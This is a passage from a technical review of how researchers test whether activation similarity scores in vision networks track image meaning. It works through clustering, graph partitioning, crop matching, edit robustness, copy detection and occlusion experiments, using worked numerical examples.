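| ResNeXt-26 | 99.24% | 98.31% |
| DenseNet-28 | 98.59% | 69.87% |

In four of the five networks, K-means recovered the digits almost perfectly, even though nearly every training image had a unique pattern. Images of a seven, for example, therefore have distinct patterns that are close together. This test is cleaner than one on a chosen subset of neurons because no neurons were selected by class.

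The DenseNet result shows that similarity scores can pass one form of the test without passing another. Almost every image had neighbours of its own class, but the classes did not form ten compact groups. This could happen if, for example, sevens with and without a crossbar formed separate clusters. Each seven would have other sevens as neighbours, but many pairs of sevens would have low similarity, so an AUC over all pairs would be lower than the nearest-neighbour accuracy suggests.

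MNIST is an easy dataset of centred white digits on black, and a nearest-neighbour search on the raw pixels already classifies most of them correctly. The K-means results are harder to explain by pixels alone, but CIFAR-10 is a more demanding test. He and colleagues trained plain networks with five hidden layers on it, and nearest-neighbour accuracy on the patterns reached about 50 per cent, compared with 10 per cent by chance. The networks' own test accuracy was similar.

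Other results from He and colleagues connect this structure to training. An untrained network also gave almost every MNIST image its own pattern, but the patterns recovered the digits poorly, and accuracy rose with training. Unique patterns are therefore not evidence of semantic content. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, first-layer patterns recovered the classes relatively poorly, while patterns from the last hidden layer did about as well as those from the whole network. When they gave 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the MNIST training images random labels, the patterns still recovered the digits, though less well.

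### Splitting two classes in ResNet-50

Jamil and colleagues took two classes of ImageNet photographs at a time and asked whether Hamming similarities alone could divide the images correctly. They used Fiedler partitioning, a method from graph theory, which works as follows:

1. Take the representational similarity matrix of normalised Hamming similarities and call it A.
2. Add up each row of A, place the sums on the diagonal of a matrix D, and compute L = D − A, the Laplacian.
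3. Find the eigenvectors of L, which are the vectors that L only stretches or shrinks. Each has an eigenvalue, the factor by which L stretches it. The smallest eigenvalue is 0, and the eigenvector that belongs to the next smallest is the Fiedler vector. It contains one number for each image.
4. Put the images with positive numbers in one group and those with negative numbers in the other.

The method works because, among all vectors v of the same length whose entries add up to 0, the Fiedler vector makes the following sum over pairs as small as possible:

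Σ Aᵢⱼ (vᵢ − vⱼ)²

A pair with high similarity adds a lot to the sum unless its two images have nearly equal numbers, so similar images tend to get numbers with the same sign. Suppose two tench photographs and two snake photographs have a similarity of 0.9 within each class and 0.5 between classes. The vector (1, 1, −1, −1) has an eigenvalue of 2, while vectors that split a class, such as (1, −1, 0, 0), have an eigenvalue of 2.8. The Fiedler vector is therefore (1, 1, −1, −1), and its signs separate the tench from the snakes.

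Jamil and colleagues partitioned 100 validation images, 50 of tench and 50 of thunder snakes, at each of ResNet-50's 17 ReLU layers. The table gives the results for seven of these layers. Chance is 50 per cent.

| Layer | Overall accuracy | Tench | Thunder snake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 24% | 96% |
| 4 | 52% | 4% | 100% |
| 8 | 59% | 18% | 100% |
| 10 | 90% | 86% | 94% |
| 14 | 73% | 46% | 100% |
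| 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 17 | 99% | 98% | 100% |

Fiedler partitioning separates the classes almost without error in the last three layers, but accuracy does not rise steadily before that. The figures for each class help explain why. At layer 4, the method put two tench in one group and the remaining 98 images in the other. At layer 8, it split off nine tench. The method divides images where the similarities between them are weakest, which in these layers was between a few unusual tench and everything else. The remaining tench might still have been somewhat more similar to one another than to the snakes, so an accuracy near 50 per cent does not imply an AUC near 0.5, and the two measures could rank the layers differently.

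Jamil and colleagues ran the same test on three other pairs of classes. The results for tench against goldfish and for Rhodesian ridgebacks (a breed of dog) against monarch butterflies were comparable to those for tench against thunder snakes. The results for thunder snakes against ringneck snakes were slightly worse. The researchers suggest that binary patterns may be too coarse to capture the fine differences between two kinds of snake, although the patterns did separate two kinds of fish.

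They also combined classes. With tench and goldfish as one group and the two snakes as the other, accuracy in the last three layers was 94.5, 97.5 and 99 per cent. With Persian and Egyptian cats in place of the snakes, it was 98, 99 and 99.5 per cent.

All of these figures come from the 1,000 neurons per layer that Jamil and colleagues selected by class label, using a chi-square statistic. Selecting neurons this way can turn a small difference in similarity into a large one. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,352 neurons in the last layer are active for 80 per cent of tench images and 20 per cent of snake images, and that each of the others is active for a random half of all images. On the 1,000 informative neurons, the average Hamming similarity is 0.68 for same-class pairs and 0.32 for different-class pairs. Over the whole layer, the averages are 0.502 and 0.498.

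The separation holds on new images, but finding 1,000 neurons that produce it in a late layer is close to showing that someone could train a classifier on that layer. Jamil and colleagues do not report the same test on 1,000 randomly chosen neurons or on whole layers. Either test would have shown whether two tench photographs have similar activation patterns overall. The selection makes the weak results in the early layers more convincing, because even the 1,000 most informative neurons there did not cleanly separate the pairs.

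### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is a photograph with small pixel changes that cause a network to misclassify it, although a person would usually still recognise the object. Jamil and colleagues also tested whether binary patterns distinguish such images from the originals. They made adversarial versions of ImageNet photographs with three methods, took a fourth set from an existing collection, and trained a linear classifier on patterns from ResNet-50's last ReLU layer.

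For photographs from 100 randomly selected classes, the classifier's accuracy was 91.7 to 97.8 per cent with 1,000 neurons, depending on the method of attack, and 97 to 99.2 per cent with 2,048 neurons. A classifier that used the 2,048 ordinary activations just before the output had an accuracy of 90.2 to 97.7 per cent. Jamil and colleagues conclude that binary patterns do at least as well as ordinary activations.

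One step in the published procedure could produce this result by itself. It selects the most informative neurons separately for the original and the adversarial images, then stacks the two sets of shortened patterns into one table. Any column can therefore hold one neuron for the originals and a different neuron for the adversarial images. The classifier can learn to tell the two kinds of image apart by which neurons the columns contain, even if no neuron has changed its response.

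Small differences in how often the neurons are active would be enough to separate the two sets. Suppose that, in each of the 1,000 columns, the neuron selected for the originals is active for 60 per cent of images and the one selected for the adversarial images is active for 40 per cent. An original then has about 600 active columns and an adversarial image about 400. If the neurons are independent, these counts have a standard deviation of only about 15, so counting active columns would distinguish the sets almost perfectly. Even two random halves of one set of ordinary photographs might become separable if the selection picked different neurons for each half.

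This flaw does not affect the classifier that used ordinary activations, because it did not involve selecting neurons. Its accuracy shows that adversarial images affect the network's activations in a detectable way. It is unclear how much of that effect remains in the binary patterns, and selecting the neurons once from both sets together would be a simple way to find out. Jamil and colleagues also compared the two representations directly and found a correlation of 0.62 between a dissimilarity matrix based on Hamming distance and one based on cosine distance.

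An adversarial photograph of a goldfish still shows a goldfish, so a semantic similarity score should place it close to the original. Separating the two would therefore not be a success for the score, even with a sound procedure. Easy separation suggests that the activations reflect the attack or the network's wrong answer. A more useful test would compare the adversarial goldfish with ordinary images of goldfish and of the class the network mistakes it for.

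### Testing with the labels used in training

All of these image experiments used the labels the network had learned to predict as the reference measure. This makes the tests partly circular, because training on those labels already tends to push images of the same class together in the last layer. The separation of tench and snakes at layer 17 therefore shows little beyond the fact that ResNet-50 can tell them apart. The CIFAR-10 results from He and colleagues are consistent with this, since the patterns recovered the classes about as well as the networks classified the images.

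A circular test can still be a good test of the score. If a network is known to distinguish two classes, a score that cannot separate them in the late layers is missing information that those layers contain. Binary patterns could have failed in this way because they discard the strength of every response. In Leon's parity task, the Jaccard similarity of the hidden layer barely reflected the class. K-means results from He et al. show that Hamming distance does not have this problem for most of their networks on MNIST.

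The combined classes partly avoid this problem. Under the training labels, a tench is no closer to a goldfish than to a snake, so the labels don't require the two fish to have similar activation patterns. But the result still depends on how the neurons were selected, and Jamil and colleagues don't make clear whether they selected neurons that distinguished any of the four classes or neurons that distinguished fish from snakes. The grouping of fish against snakes is a finding about the network only in the first case, because the second method builds the grouping into the score.

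Misclassified photographs provide another check with no extra work. For example, the network may classify a photograph of a tench as a snake. If the photograph's activations are closer to those of other tench, the similarity score reflects information in the image that is missing from the final classification. If they are closer to those of snakes, the score mainly reflects that classification.

A more thorough remedy is to test on held-out classes. A researcher could train a network on 900 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and then compare pairs from the other 100, whose labels could not have influenced the weights. The choice of classes matters, because a network trained to distinguish goldfish from other fish has probably learned features of fins and scales, and will perform better on a held-out species of fish than on a held-out musical instrument. Holding out classes also doesn't remove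 the effect of backgrounds. Tench photographs often include an angler, so a score that depends on the angler will still rate them as similar even if the network never trained on tench.

Self-supervised networks learn from images without class labels, for example by adjusting their weights until two crops of the same photograph produce similar activations. If same-class pairs still score higher in such a network, the labels cannot be the reason, provided that the researcher does not use them to select neurons. People still influence the outcome through their choice of photographs. When most photographs show one large object, two crops of a photograph usually show parts of the same object, and the network learns to produce similar activations for them. This training also directly rewards similar activations for altered copies of an image, so the circularity affects near-duplicate pairs instead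 of same-class pairs.

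## Near-duplicate pairs: crops, shifts and edits

Testing a similarity score on near-duplicates requires no class labels, because the researcher only checks whether an altered copy scores closer to the original than unrelated images do. If the copy scores low, the score must depend on something other than meaning, since the meaning has not changed. A high score is only weak evidence that the measure tracks meaning, because most of the pixels have not changed either.

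Even a method without a neural network can pass a near-duplicate test. In *Needle In A Haystack, Fast*, Vallez, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2022) compared ways of finding altered copies of images that circulate online. Two performed excellently. One compares the activations of SimCLR v2, a self-supervised network, and the other compares Dhash codes. Dhash divides an image into blocks and writes a 1 or a 0 for each pair of neighbouring blocks, depending on which is brighter. A row of blocks with brightnesses 10, 40 and 20 becomes 1, 0, and brightening the whole image by 5 leaves the code unchanged. The distance between two codes is their Hamming distance, the number of positions where they differ.

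Such codes work less well when an edit moves the content. *MONET* (2026), a paper on a dataset of 111.5 million images, reports that a related code finds copies that differ only in compression or scaling. It also reports that the code of a flipped or cropped copy can differ from the original's in as many digits as the code of an unrelated image. Moving the content also causes problems for many activation-based scores.

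### Two crops of one photograph

A convolutional layer produces a short activation vector for each position in the image, with one value per filter. The usual similarity scores join these vectors into one long vector and compare two images position by position. With S positions, the dot product of two images x and y is

K(x, y) = x₁·y₁ + x₂·y₂ + … + x_S·y_S

where x₁ is the short vector at the first position of x. The top left corner of one image is therefore compared only with the top left corner of the other.

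Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling Semantic Similarity from Spatial Alignment for Neural Networks*, tested how spatial alignment affects the similarity scores of near-duplicates. They took ImageNet photographs reduced to 84 × 84 pixels and cut two 64 × 64 crops from each, one from the upper left corner and one from the lower left. The crops share 44 × 64 pixels, or 69 per cent of their area, but the shared part sits 20 pixels higher in the lower-left crop. The researchers ran the crops through a trained ResNet18 and scored them with a radial basis function, which turns Euclidean distance into a similarity between 0 and 1.

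Overlapping crops scored low in every layer except the last, where they stood out slightly. Their scores overlapped heavily with those of unrelated images, which Wald and colleagues show in plots without giving an AUC. The network still represented the shared content, but at different positions. Its filters are the same everywhere, so a fin that moves 20 pixels produces nearly the same short vector at a new position. The usual score then compares the fin with whatever now occupies its old place. In later layers each position covers more of the image, so the same shift moves the content by fewer positions.

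### Matching positions before scoring

Wald and colleagues' remedy is to pair up the positions before comparing them:

1. Compute the dot product of every short vector in x with every short vector in y.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing of positions with the largest total.
3. Reorder the positions of y to fit this pairing, and compute the score as usual.

Suppose a layer has two positions and two filters, one for fins and one for water. Image x has a fin on the left, which gives the vector (3, 0), and water on the right, which gives (0, 1). Image y has the same fin and water with their positions swapped.

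| | y left: (0, 1) | y right: (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| x left: (3, 0) | 0 | 9 |
| x right: (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The usual score adds the two entries where the positions agree, which gives 0. The other pairing gives 9 + 1 = 10. Each image's full activation vector has length √10, so the cosine similarity rises from 0 to 1.

With matching, the overlapping crops separated clearly from unrelated images throughout ResNet18. Wald and colleagues found a similar improvement in the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which uses 16 × 16 pixel patches. They chose a shift that was not a multiple of 16, so that no two patches would contain exactly the same pixels.

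Matching can't lower a pair's score, because leaving the positions in their original order is one of the possible pairings. It therefore raises the scores of unrelated images too. On small ImageNet photographs, the usual similarity was on average about 30 per cent below the matched one, and more than 40 per cent below it in the layers with the most positions. A higher score for overlapping crops is therefore evidence only if it rises by more than the scores of unrelated pairs, as it did here.

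Finding the best pairing is slow. For a layer with 64 × 64 positions, the fastest exact method took 1.52 seconds per pair of images on one processor core, so a similarity matrix for 100 images would take about two hours. An approximation that matches the vectors in batches of 512 took 0.17 seconds and reached 96.8 per cent of the maximum.

Averaging the short vectors over the whole image, as Chen and colleagues did with their aerial photographs, ignores position with much less computation. *Factorized MLLM Embeddings for Composed Image Retrieval* (2026) cleans training data this way. It averages the patch vectors of DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer, and discards pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.99 as near-duplicates. This removed 743 of 58,219 pairs in one dataset.

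Averaging discards more information than matching does. Suppose a third image contains a faint mixture of fin and water, with the vector (1.5, 0.5) at both positions. Its average is the same as that of x, so the averaged vectors have a cosine similarity of 1, but the matched similarity is only 0.71. It is unclear whether this advantage of matching matters in practice, because Wald and colleagues did not compare their method with established retrieval methods, which usually summarise an image in a single vector.

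### Retrieval and predicted classes

Wald and colleagues also tested matching on EgoObjects, a collection of video frames in which several videos show the same scene from different angles and in different lighting. For each of 2,000 query images, they retrieved the most similar of 5,000 others, excluding frames from the same video. They compared the objects in the two images using the F1 score, which is twice the number of objects in common divided by the total number of objects in both images. If the query shows two cups and a laptop, and the retrieved image shows a cup, a laptop and a book, F1 is 4/6, or 0.67.

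| Network | Trained to | F1, usual cosine | F1, matched cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPSeg | outline objects described in text | 0.280 | 0.835 |
| SAM | outline objects | 0.614 | 0.804 |
| BiT-50 | classify images | 0.750 | 0.846 |
| CLIP | match images with captions | 0.784 | 0.858 |
| DINOv2 | give similar activations to altered crops | 0.827 | 0.876 |

Matching improved retrieval for every network, most of all for CLIPSeg and SAM, whose activations have many positions. For a query image of a blender, SAM's usual scores retrieved pictures of a light switch, probably because a similar-looking object was in the same place. The matched scores retrieved the blender from other angles. For DINOv2, the benefit shrank from 0.075 with a collection of 2,500 images to 0.032 with 10,000. Wald and colleagues suggest this is because a larger collection is more likely to contain an image with the same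 objects in the same places.

Finding the same blender again is more like finding a near-duplicate than recognising that two different blenders are the same kind of object. A second retrieval test used street scenes from Cityscapes and measured which object categories two images shared. Matching raised the cosine result from 0.662 to 0.694 for CLIPSeg and by about 0.01 for the other networks. With the dot product, matching slightly lowered the results for CLIPSeg and SAM. Many of the scenes contain most of the categories, which leaves little room for any score to do well or badly.

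The third test was whether images with similar activations also receive similar predictions. For pairs drawn from 2,000 ImageNet images, Wald and colleagues measured the difference between a classifier's predicted class probabilities using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. They correlated this divergence with the similarity of the pair's activations in the last hidden layer, so a good similarity score should give a strongly negative correlation. Matching made the correlation more negative in 19 of 21 combinations of network and similarity measure. For cosine similarity, it strengthened from −0.276 to −0.326 in ResNet18 and from −0.046 to −0.100 in ViT-B/16, but weakened from −0.134 to −0.098 in ConvNeXt V2, a newer convolutional network.

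Even with a correlation of −0.326, the score accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in the divergence. One likely reason is that only about one pair in 1,000 shares a class, so the predictions for most pairs differ almost completely, which leaves little variation to explain. Rank correlations on a larger sample were less consistent. Matching improved the cosine result for ViT-B/16 from −0.013 to −0.230 but changed the ResNet50 result from −0.032 to 0.007.

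### When arrangement carries meaning

Wald and colleagues justify ignoring position by arguing that where an object appears affects neither human perception nor classifiers. This is reasonable when a goldfish moves across the picture, but free matching also ignores how its parts fit together, and whether a cup is on the table or under it. An earlier method by Williams and colleagues allowed only shifts of the whole grid of positions, which keeps more of the arrangement. Wald and colleagues considered that too restrictive because a network can also learn to ignore rotations and mirror images.

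Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, made pairs of images that differ only in the arrangement of their 16 square patches. In one pair, the patches show a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both images correctly. With nine categories, this would happen by chance about 1 per cent of the time. A standard ViT-B/16 scored 23.61 per cent, DINOv2 61.11 per cent and SigLIP, a transformer trained to match images with text, 77.78 per cent. BagNet, whose activations each depend on only a small area of the image, stayed near chance.

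Matching the patches directly would make the wolf and the elephant count as identical. In a deep layer, the result depends on how much the vector at each position reflects the rest of the image. BagNet's vectors reflect little beyond their own area, so the two animals should still score as nearly identical. DINOv2's vectors probably differ more, because its middle layers combine information across distant patches. When Doshi and colleagues prevented this, its score on the anagrams dropped sharply. So matched scores could still distinguish the two animals in DINOv2. Doshi and colleagues measured classification, not similarity, but their images would make a good test of similarity scores. Two wolves should score higher than a wolf and an elephant made of the same patches.

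### Which edits preserve meaning

Testing a score on altered copies requires first deciding which alterations preserve an image's meaning. *But Are These Images Conceptually Similar?* (Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues, 2026) specifies them for photographs of people wearing clothes. Its Conceptual Similarity score, CSIM, uses activations from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. Each activation vector is approximated as a weighted sum of a few entries from a dictionary of 1,000 learned directions, called concepts. One concept might correspond to stripes and another to long sleeves. CSIM is the cosine similarity between two images' lists of weights.

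They expected high scores for edits that preserve content and low scores for those that destroy it. The table compares CSIM with SSIM, a standard pixel-based measure.

| Edit | Classed as | CSIM | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild compression | preserving | 1 | 0.988 |
| Horizontal flip | preserving | 0.995 | 0.827 |
| Shift | preserving | 0.953 | 0.663 |
| Rotation by up to 3 degrees | preserving | 0.946 | 0.823 |
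| Padding | preserving | 0.917 | 0.590 |
| Grayscale | destroying | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Inverted colours | destroying | 0.956 | 0.118 |
| Heavy compression | destroying | 0.850 | 0.877 |
| Heavy blur | destroying | 0.819 | 0.830 |
| Plain white image | destroying | 0.069 | 0.731 |
| Plain black image | destroying | 0.054 | 0.004 |
| Random noise | destroying | 0.051 | 0.043 |

CSIM handles shifts and blank images much better than SSIM, on which a plain white image scores higher than a shifted copy of the original. But a grayscale copy scores 0.997 on CSIM, higher than a flipped one, and a copy with inverted colours still scores 0.956. Roberts and colleagues attribute these exceptions to the DINOv3 activations. Networks in this family typically learn from crops with randomly altered colours, some in grayscale, so training would make their activations less sensitive to colour changes, which the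 test classes as destructive.

Whether the grayscale result is a failure depends on what the scores are used for. Colour matters to a shopper looking for a red dress but not to someone sorting dresses from trousers. *Benchmarking unsupervised near-duplicate image detection* (Morra and Lamberti, 2019) lists conversion to black and white among the cosmetic changes that leave an image a near-duplicate of the original. Whether a flip matters also depends on the use. Mirroring a chest X-ray moves the heart to the wrong side, although mirroring a plain shirt changes nothing of interest.

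How the edits are classified can determine the result of the test. Under Roberts and colleagues' classification, with each edit treated as one observation, the preserving edits score higher than the destroying ones in 28 of 35 comparisons, an AUC of 0.80. If grayscale and inverted colours count as preserving instead, the same CSIM scores place every preserving edit above every destroying one, and the AUC is 1.

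CSIM's scores for altered copies are also high partly because Roberts and colleagues chose the dictionary of 1,000 concepts by searching for the settings that worked best on this robustness task. They left a comparison with human judgement to future work. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) runs a related test on scores that compare an image with text, and includes a human check. Turning images upside down raised these scores by about 6 to 8 per cent, and the human check ruled out a perceived change of meaning as the explanation.

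Another weakness is the choice of dissimilar images. It is much easier to tell a photograph of a shirt from a blank image or random noise than from a photograph of a different shirt. The closest to a realistic baseline comes from a separate experiment, which used another set of clothing photographs and a smaller dictionary. Garments that differed in features such as pattern or sleeve length had average similarity scores between 0.42 and 0.63.

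In that experiment, the user could also decide what counts as similar by choosing which concepts to include. The average similarity between long-sleeved and short-sleeved garments was 0.50 with all concepts included, 0.59 without the sleeve concepts, and 0.09 with only the sleeve concepts. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to human ratings by asking people to compare images on a named aspect, such as colour, pose or background.

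### Copies and lookalikes

Images that merely look alike are harder to compare than blank or unrelated ones, and research on copy detection provides many of them. *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (Lu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) reports results on DISC21, where a system must find heavily edited copies among a million reference images. The main measure, micro average precision, is calculated from a single ranking of all candidate pairs and is high when true copies come first. The cosine similarity of activations from DINO, the first network of the DINO family, reached 20.0 per cent. SSCD, which was trained to detect copies, reached 61.5 per cent, and Lu and colleagues' own network reached 70.5 per cent.

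A network that gives similar activations to two different photographs of squirrels is useful for recognising squirrels, but the similarity makes it harder to tell which photograph someone copied. A score can therefore do badly at copy detection because it tracks meaning, so DINO's result does not mean that its activations lack semantic content. Success at copy detection is also not evidence that a score tracks meaning.

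Two medical images can get a high similarity score without one being a copy of the other. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) used SigLIP activations to look for test images that also appeared in a collection of published figures. The search flagged 20 images, but on inspection at most one was a true duplicate. The other 19 matches showed different patients in the same kind of scan from the same angle. Such matches are good for sorting scans by type but may be bad for diagnosis.

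Lookalikes can also make a good system much less reliable. On a difficult version of DISC21, Lu and colleagues recovered 78.2 per cent of the copies with 90 per cent of reported matches correct. On NDEC, which adds hard negatives (lookalikes that are not copies), they recovered 36.8 per cent at the same precision, although the two tests also differ in other ways. The system they tested processes both images together instead of comparing separate activation vectors, which should make it better at noticing small differences.

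The opposite case, in which two images share a meaning but few pixels, is more informative about semantic content. *SciFigPlag-Bench* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes such pairs in a test for plagiarised scientific figures. Some of its 2,582 reused figures are charts redrawn in another form from the same data, such as a line chart turned into a heatmap. Its 2,541 negative pairs look similar but are not copies. Several of the models tested, which answer questions about images, found nearly all the reused figures but also accepted many lookalikes. GPT-5.4 recognised 99 per cent of the reused figures, but its precision of 76.8 per cent implies that it also accepted about 30 per cent of the lookalikes. An activation-based score could be tested on the same pairs. If it ranked redrawn charts above lookalikes, pixel similarity would be unlikely to explain the ranking.

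The way researchers collect near-duplicates can favour a particular network. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for cleaning image datasets, used DINO activations to find candidate pairs, which people then checked. In a later audit, experts labelled 450 pairs that other methods rated as similar but the DINO search had not proposed, and found 17 further duplicates. A test built only from the original candidates would never penalise DINO for missing these. Researchers who make the copies themselves avoid this problem because they know every true pair in advance, but they can test only the edits they thought of.

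## Occluded pairs

An occluded pair consists of an image and a copy in which something covers part of the object. A goldfish with its tail behind a rock is still a goldfish, so the pair counts as similar even though the copy shows less of the fish. The rest of the image stays in place, unlike in a pair of overlapping crops, so a researcher can choose exactly which part to hide.

A high score for such a pair may mean that the network represents the goldfish despite the missing tail. The score could also come from the water around the fish, or from the pixels themselves, since most of them are still identical, as with near-duplicates.

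### Covering the object and the background

A design that separates these explanations has four steps:

1. Choose a layer and a score, and collect photographs in which the outline of each object is known.
2. Cover 10, 30 and 50 per cent of the object's area, in several random places.
3. In separate copies, cover an equal area of background with patches of the same shape and colour.
4. Score each copy against its original, against other photographs of the same class, and against photographs of different classes.

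If a goldfish fills 40 per cent of a photograph, covering half of it hides 20 per cent of the picture and leaves plenty of background for step 3. If the goldfish fills more than two thirds of the photograph, there is too little background to match the covered area.

| Score with object covered | Score with background covered | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays high | The score depends mainly on the object |
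| Stays high | Falls | The score depends mainly on the background |
| Falls | Falls equally | The score depends on the area lost, or on the patch itself |
| Stays high | Stays high | The score tolerates either loss, for a reason still unknown |

Whether a score counts as high depends on the other pairs at the same layer. If different-class pairs average 0.8, an occluded pair's score of 0.85 is only a quarter of the way from that average to a perfect score of 1.

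Comparing the occluded goldfish with photographs of other goldfish rules out identical pixels as the cause of a high score, because the photographs share none. If these pairs still score higher than pairs from different classes, the visible part of the occluded picture contains information about the class. Repeating the comparison with the goldfish completely covered shows how much of that information comes from the background.

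Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether networks could find and name vehicles in images where the vehicle and the background were covered by separate amounts. A standard detector had an average precision of 98.0 per cent on uncovered images. When 60 to 80 per cent of the vehicle was covered, its precision fell to 46.3 per cent with at most a fifth of the background covered, and to 27.0 per cent with about half of the background covered. The detector therefore relied heavily on the background when little of the vehicle was visible, and a similarity score could depend on it in the same way.

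### Occluded images against their originals

*Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri, 2026) compares a vision transformer's activations for masked and unmasked versions of the same image. The network was a masked autoencoder, a type of model that learns by reconstructing photographs with most of their patches missing, typically 75 per cent. It had then been trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The researchers masked the patches in each image that received the most attention from the network, then averaged the patches' activation vectors. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the resulting vectors and those for the unmasked images.

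| Patches masked | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.954 | 0.856 | 0.855 | 0.852 | 0.805 | 0.665 |

Masking half of the most attended patches lowered the score barely more than masking a fifth of them. But Shrivastava and colleagues don't report scores for pairs of different images, so it is unclear how high 0.85 is for this layer. In their experiments with the strongest blur, images that the network still classified correctly had an average similarity of about 0.915 to their originals, while misclassified images averaged about 0.289. This layer can therefore produce low scores, so it is unlikely that all pairs score near 0.85.

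Those two averages also suggest that a single mean is a poor summary. With 90 per cent of the patches masked, the network classified 60.8 per cent of images correctly. If the averages for blur also held for masking, the overall mean would be 0.608 × 0.915 + 0.392 × 0.289, or 0.67, close to the observed 0.665. The fall could then come from a growing minority of images whose activations change sharply, while the rest stay close to their originals. Shrivastava and colleagues report a similar difference between correctly and incorrectly classified images under masking, but give no figures.

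Masking the most attended patches is not the same as covering the object, because some of those patches may be background. A useful control would mask the same number of the least attended patches. The network was also trained on images with most of their patches missing, which makes a good result more likely. Before testing blur and attention-based masking, the researchers applied 100 random masks to the same photograph and found that the resulting vectors pointed in nearly the same direction.

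Work on faces comes closer to the full design because it compares occluded images of the same person with occluded images of different people. *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* (2014) describes DeepID2+, a set of convolutional networks trained on unoccluded faces. With 40 per cent of each face occluded, the deeper layers still distinguished same-person from different-person pairs more than 90 per cent of the time, while a method based on local texture fell below 70 per cent. The networks' first layer was also sensitive to occlusion, so the robustness came from the deeper layers.

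Average activations in the last of these layers stayed largely unchanged until most of the face was covered. Binary patterns from the same layer separated uncovered pairs with 96.45 per cent accuracy using Hamming distance alone, but the occlusion tests used the full activations and a trained similarity model. Combining 25 networks gave 88.2 per cent accuracy even when only the forehead and hair were visible, so a successful match of two occluded faces can depend on hairstyle.

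*Learning Robust Object Recognition Using Composed Scenes from Generative Models* (2017) measures distances within and between classes of ImageNet objects as occlusion increases. A network trained on artificially composed scenes kept its classes relatively well separated. These distances matter because occlusion can move all images in the same direction, which lowers their similarity to the originals without mixing up the classes.

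### Responses to hidden shapes

The similarity of two activation vectors depends on how the individual neurons respond. In *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, Tripp (2016) compared neurons in AlexNet and VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network, with published recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Tripp drew outlines of simple shapes on a noisy background and covered 20, 50 or 90 per cent of the image with black blocks.

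As occlusion increased, neurons in both the monkeys and the networks responded more weakly, but the order of shapes from strongest to weakest response tended to stay the same for each neuron. Responses fell much further in the networks than in the monkeys. At 50 per cent occlusion, neurons in the second-to-last layer of VGG-16 responded weakly and about equally to every shape.

Weakening a response and flattening it affect a similarity score differently. Suppose a star causes activations of (4, 1) and a square causes (1, 4), which gives the two shapes a cosine similarity of 0.47. If occlusion weakens both of the star's activations by the same factor, the occluded star's similarity to the whole star stays at 1. If occlusion instead flattens the activations to (0.5, 0.5), the similarity to the whole star is still 0.86, but so is the similarity to the whole square. The score is high even though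 the activations no longer distinguish the two shapes.

Some of the fall in Tripp's networks came from the way the images were drawn. The outlines and the blocks were both black, whereas the monkeys had an extra cue because the shape appeared after the occluder. Drawing the shapes in red weakened the effect of occlusion, even though the blocks still hid as much of the outline. Blurring the blocks to imitate the moving occluders in some monkey experiments also weakened it, and brought AlexNet close to the monkey data. But the monkeys' neurons responded similarly to moving and stationary occluders at 50 per cent occlusion, so motion is unlikely to explain why they did better than the networks.

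*Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2017) tested AlexNet with 325 objects from five categories, including chairs, faces and fruits, and with 13,000 images that showed only randomly chosen parts of those objects. In a two-dimensional map of the activations in AlexNet's last layer before the output, whole objects formed clear groups by category. Partial objects from different categories lay closer to one another than to their whole counterparts. An occluded chair could therefore have a higher similarity score with an occluded face than with the same chair uncovered, although reducing 4,096 dimensions to two can distort distances.

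They then added recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into the same layer repeatedly. They used a Hopfield network, whose weights make stored patterns stable so that nearby patterns move towards them. For example, a network that stores (1, 1, −1, −1) can work as follows:

1. Start with the damaged pattern (1, 1, −1, 1).
2. Multiply the two patterns position by position and add the results, which gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.
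3. Multiply the stored pattern by 2 and limit each value to between −1 and 1, which restores (1, 1, −1, −1).

Tang and colleagues stored the binarised patterns of whole objects in this way, using a more elaborate rule for the weights. Over repeated steps, the patterns of partial objects moved towards those of whole objects in the same category, and classification accuracy rose significantly, to 57 per cent (chance was 20 per cent). The original patterns of the partial objects must therefore have contained some information about the category. But their greater similarity to whole objects afterwards is not independent evidence of meaning, because the recurrent connections are designed to move every pattern towards that of a stored whole object.

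### What the patch adds

A black patch hides part of an object, but it also adds edges, corners and a dark area. Suppose an image of a goldfish produces the activations (4, 0, 0) and an image of a lorry produces (0, 4, 0), and a black patch adds 4 to the third neuron without affecting the others. The goldfish's similarity to its patched copy is only 0.71, although the network has lost no information about the fish. The patched goldfish and the patched lorry have a similarity of 0.5, up from 0, because they share a patch.

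Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured this effect on the predictions of ResNet-50. As they blacked out more 16 × 16 pixel patches of ImageNet photographs, the network increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least important patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions had little relation to the original class, measured by distance in a hierarchy of word meanings.

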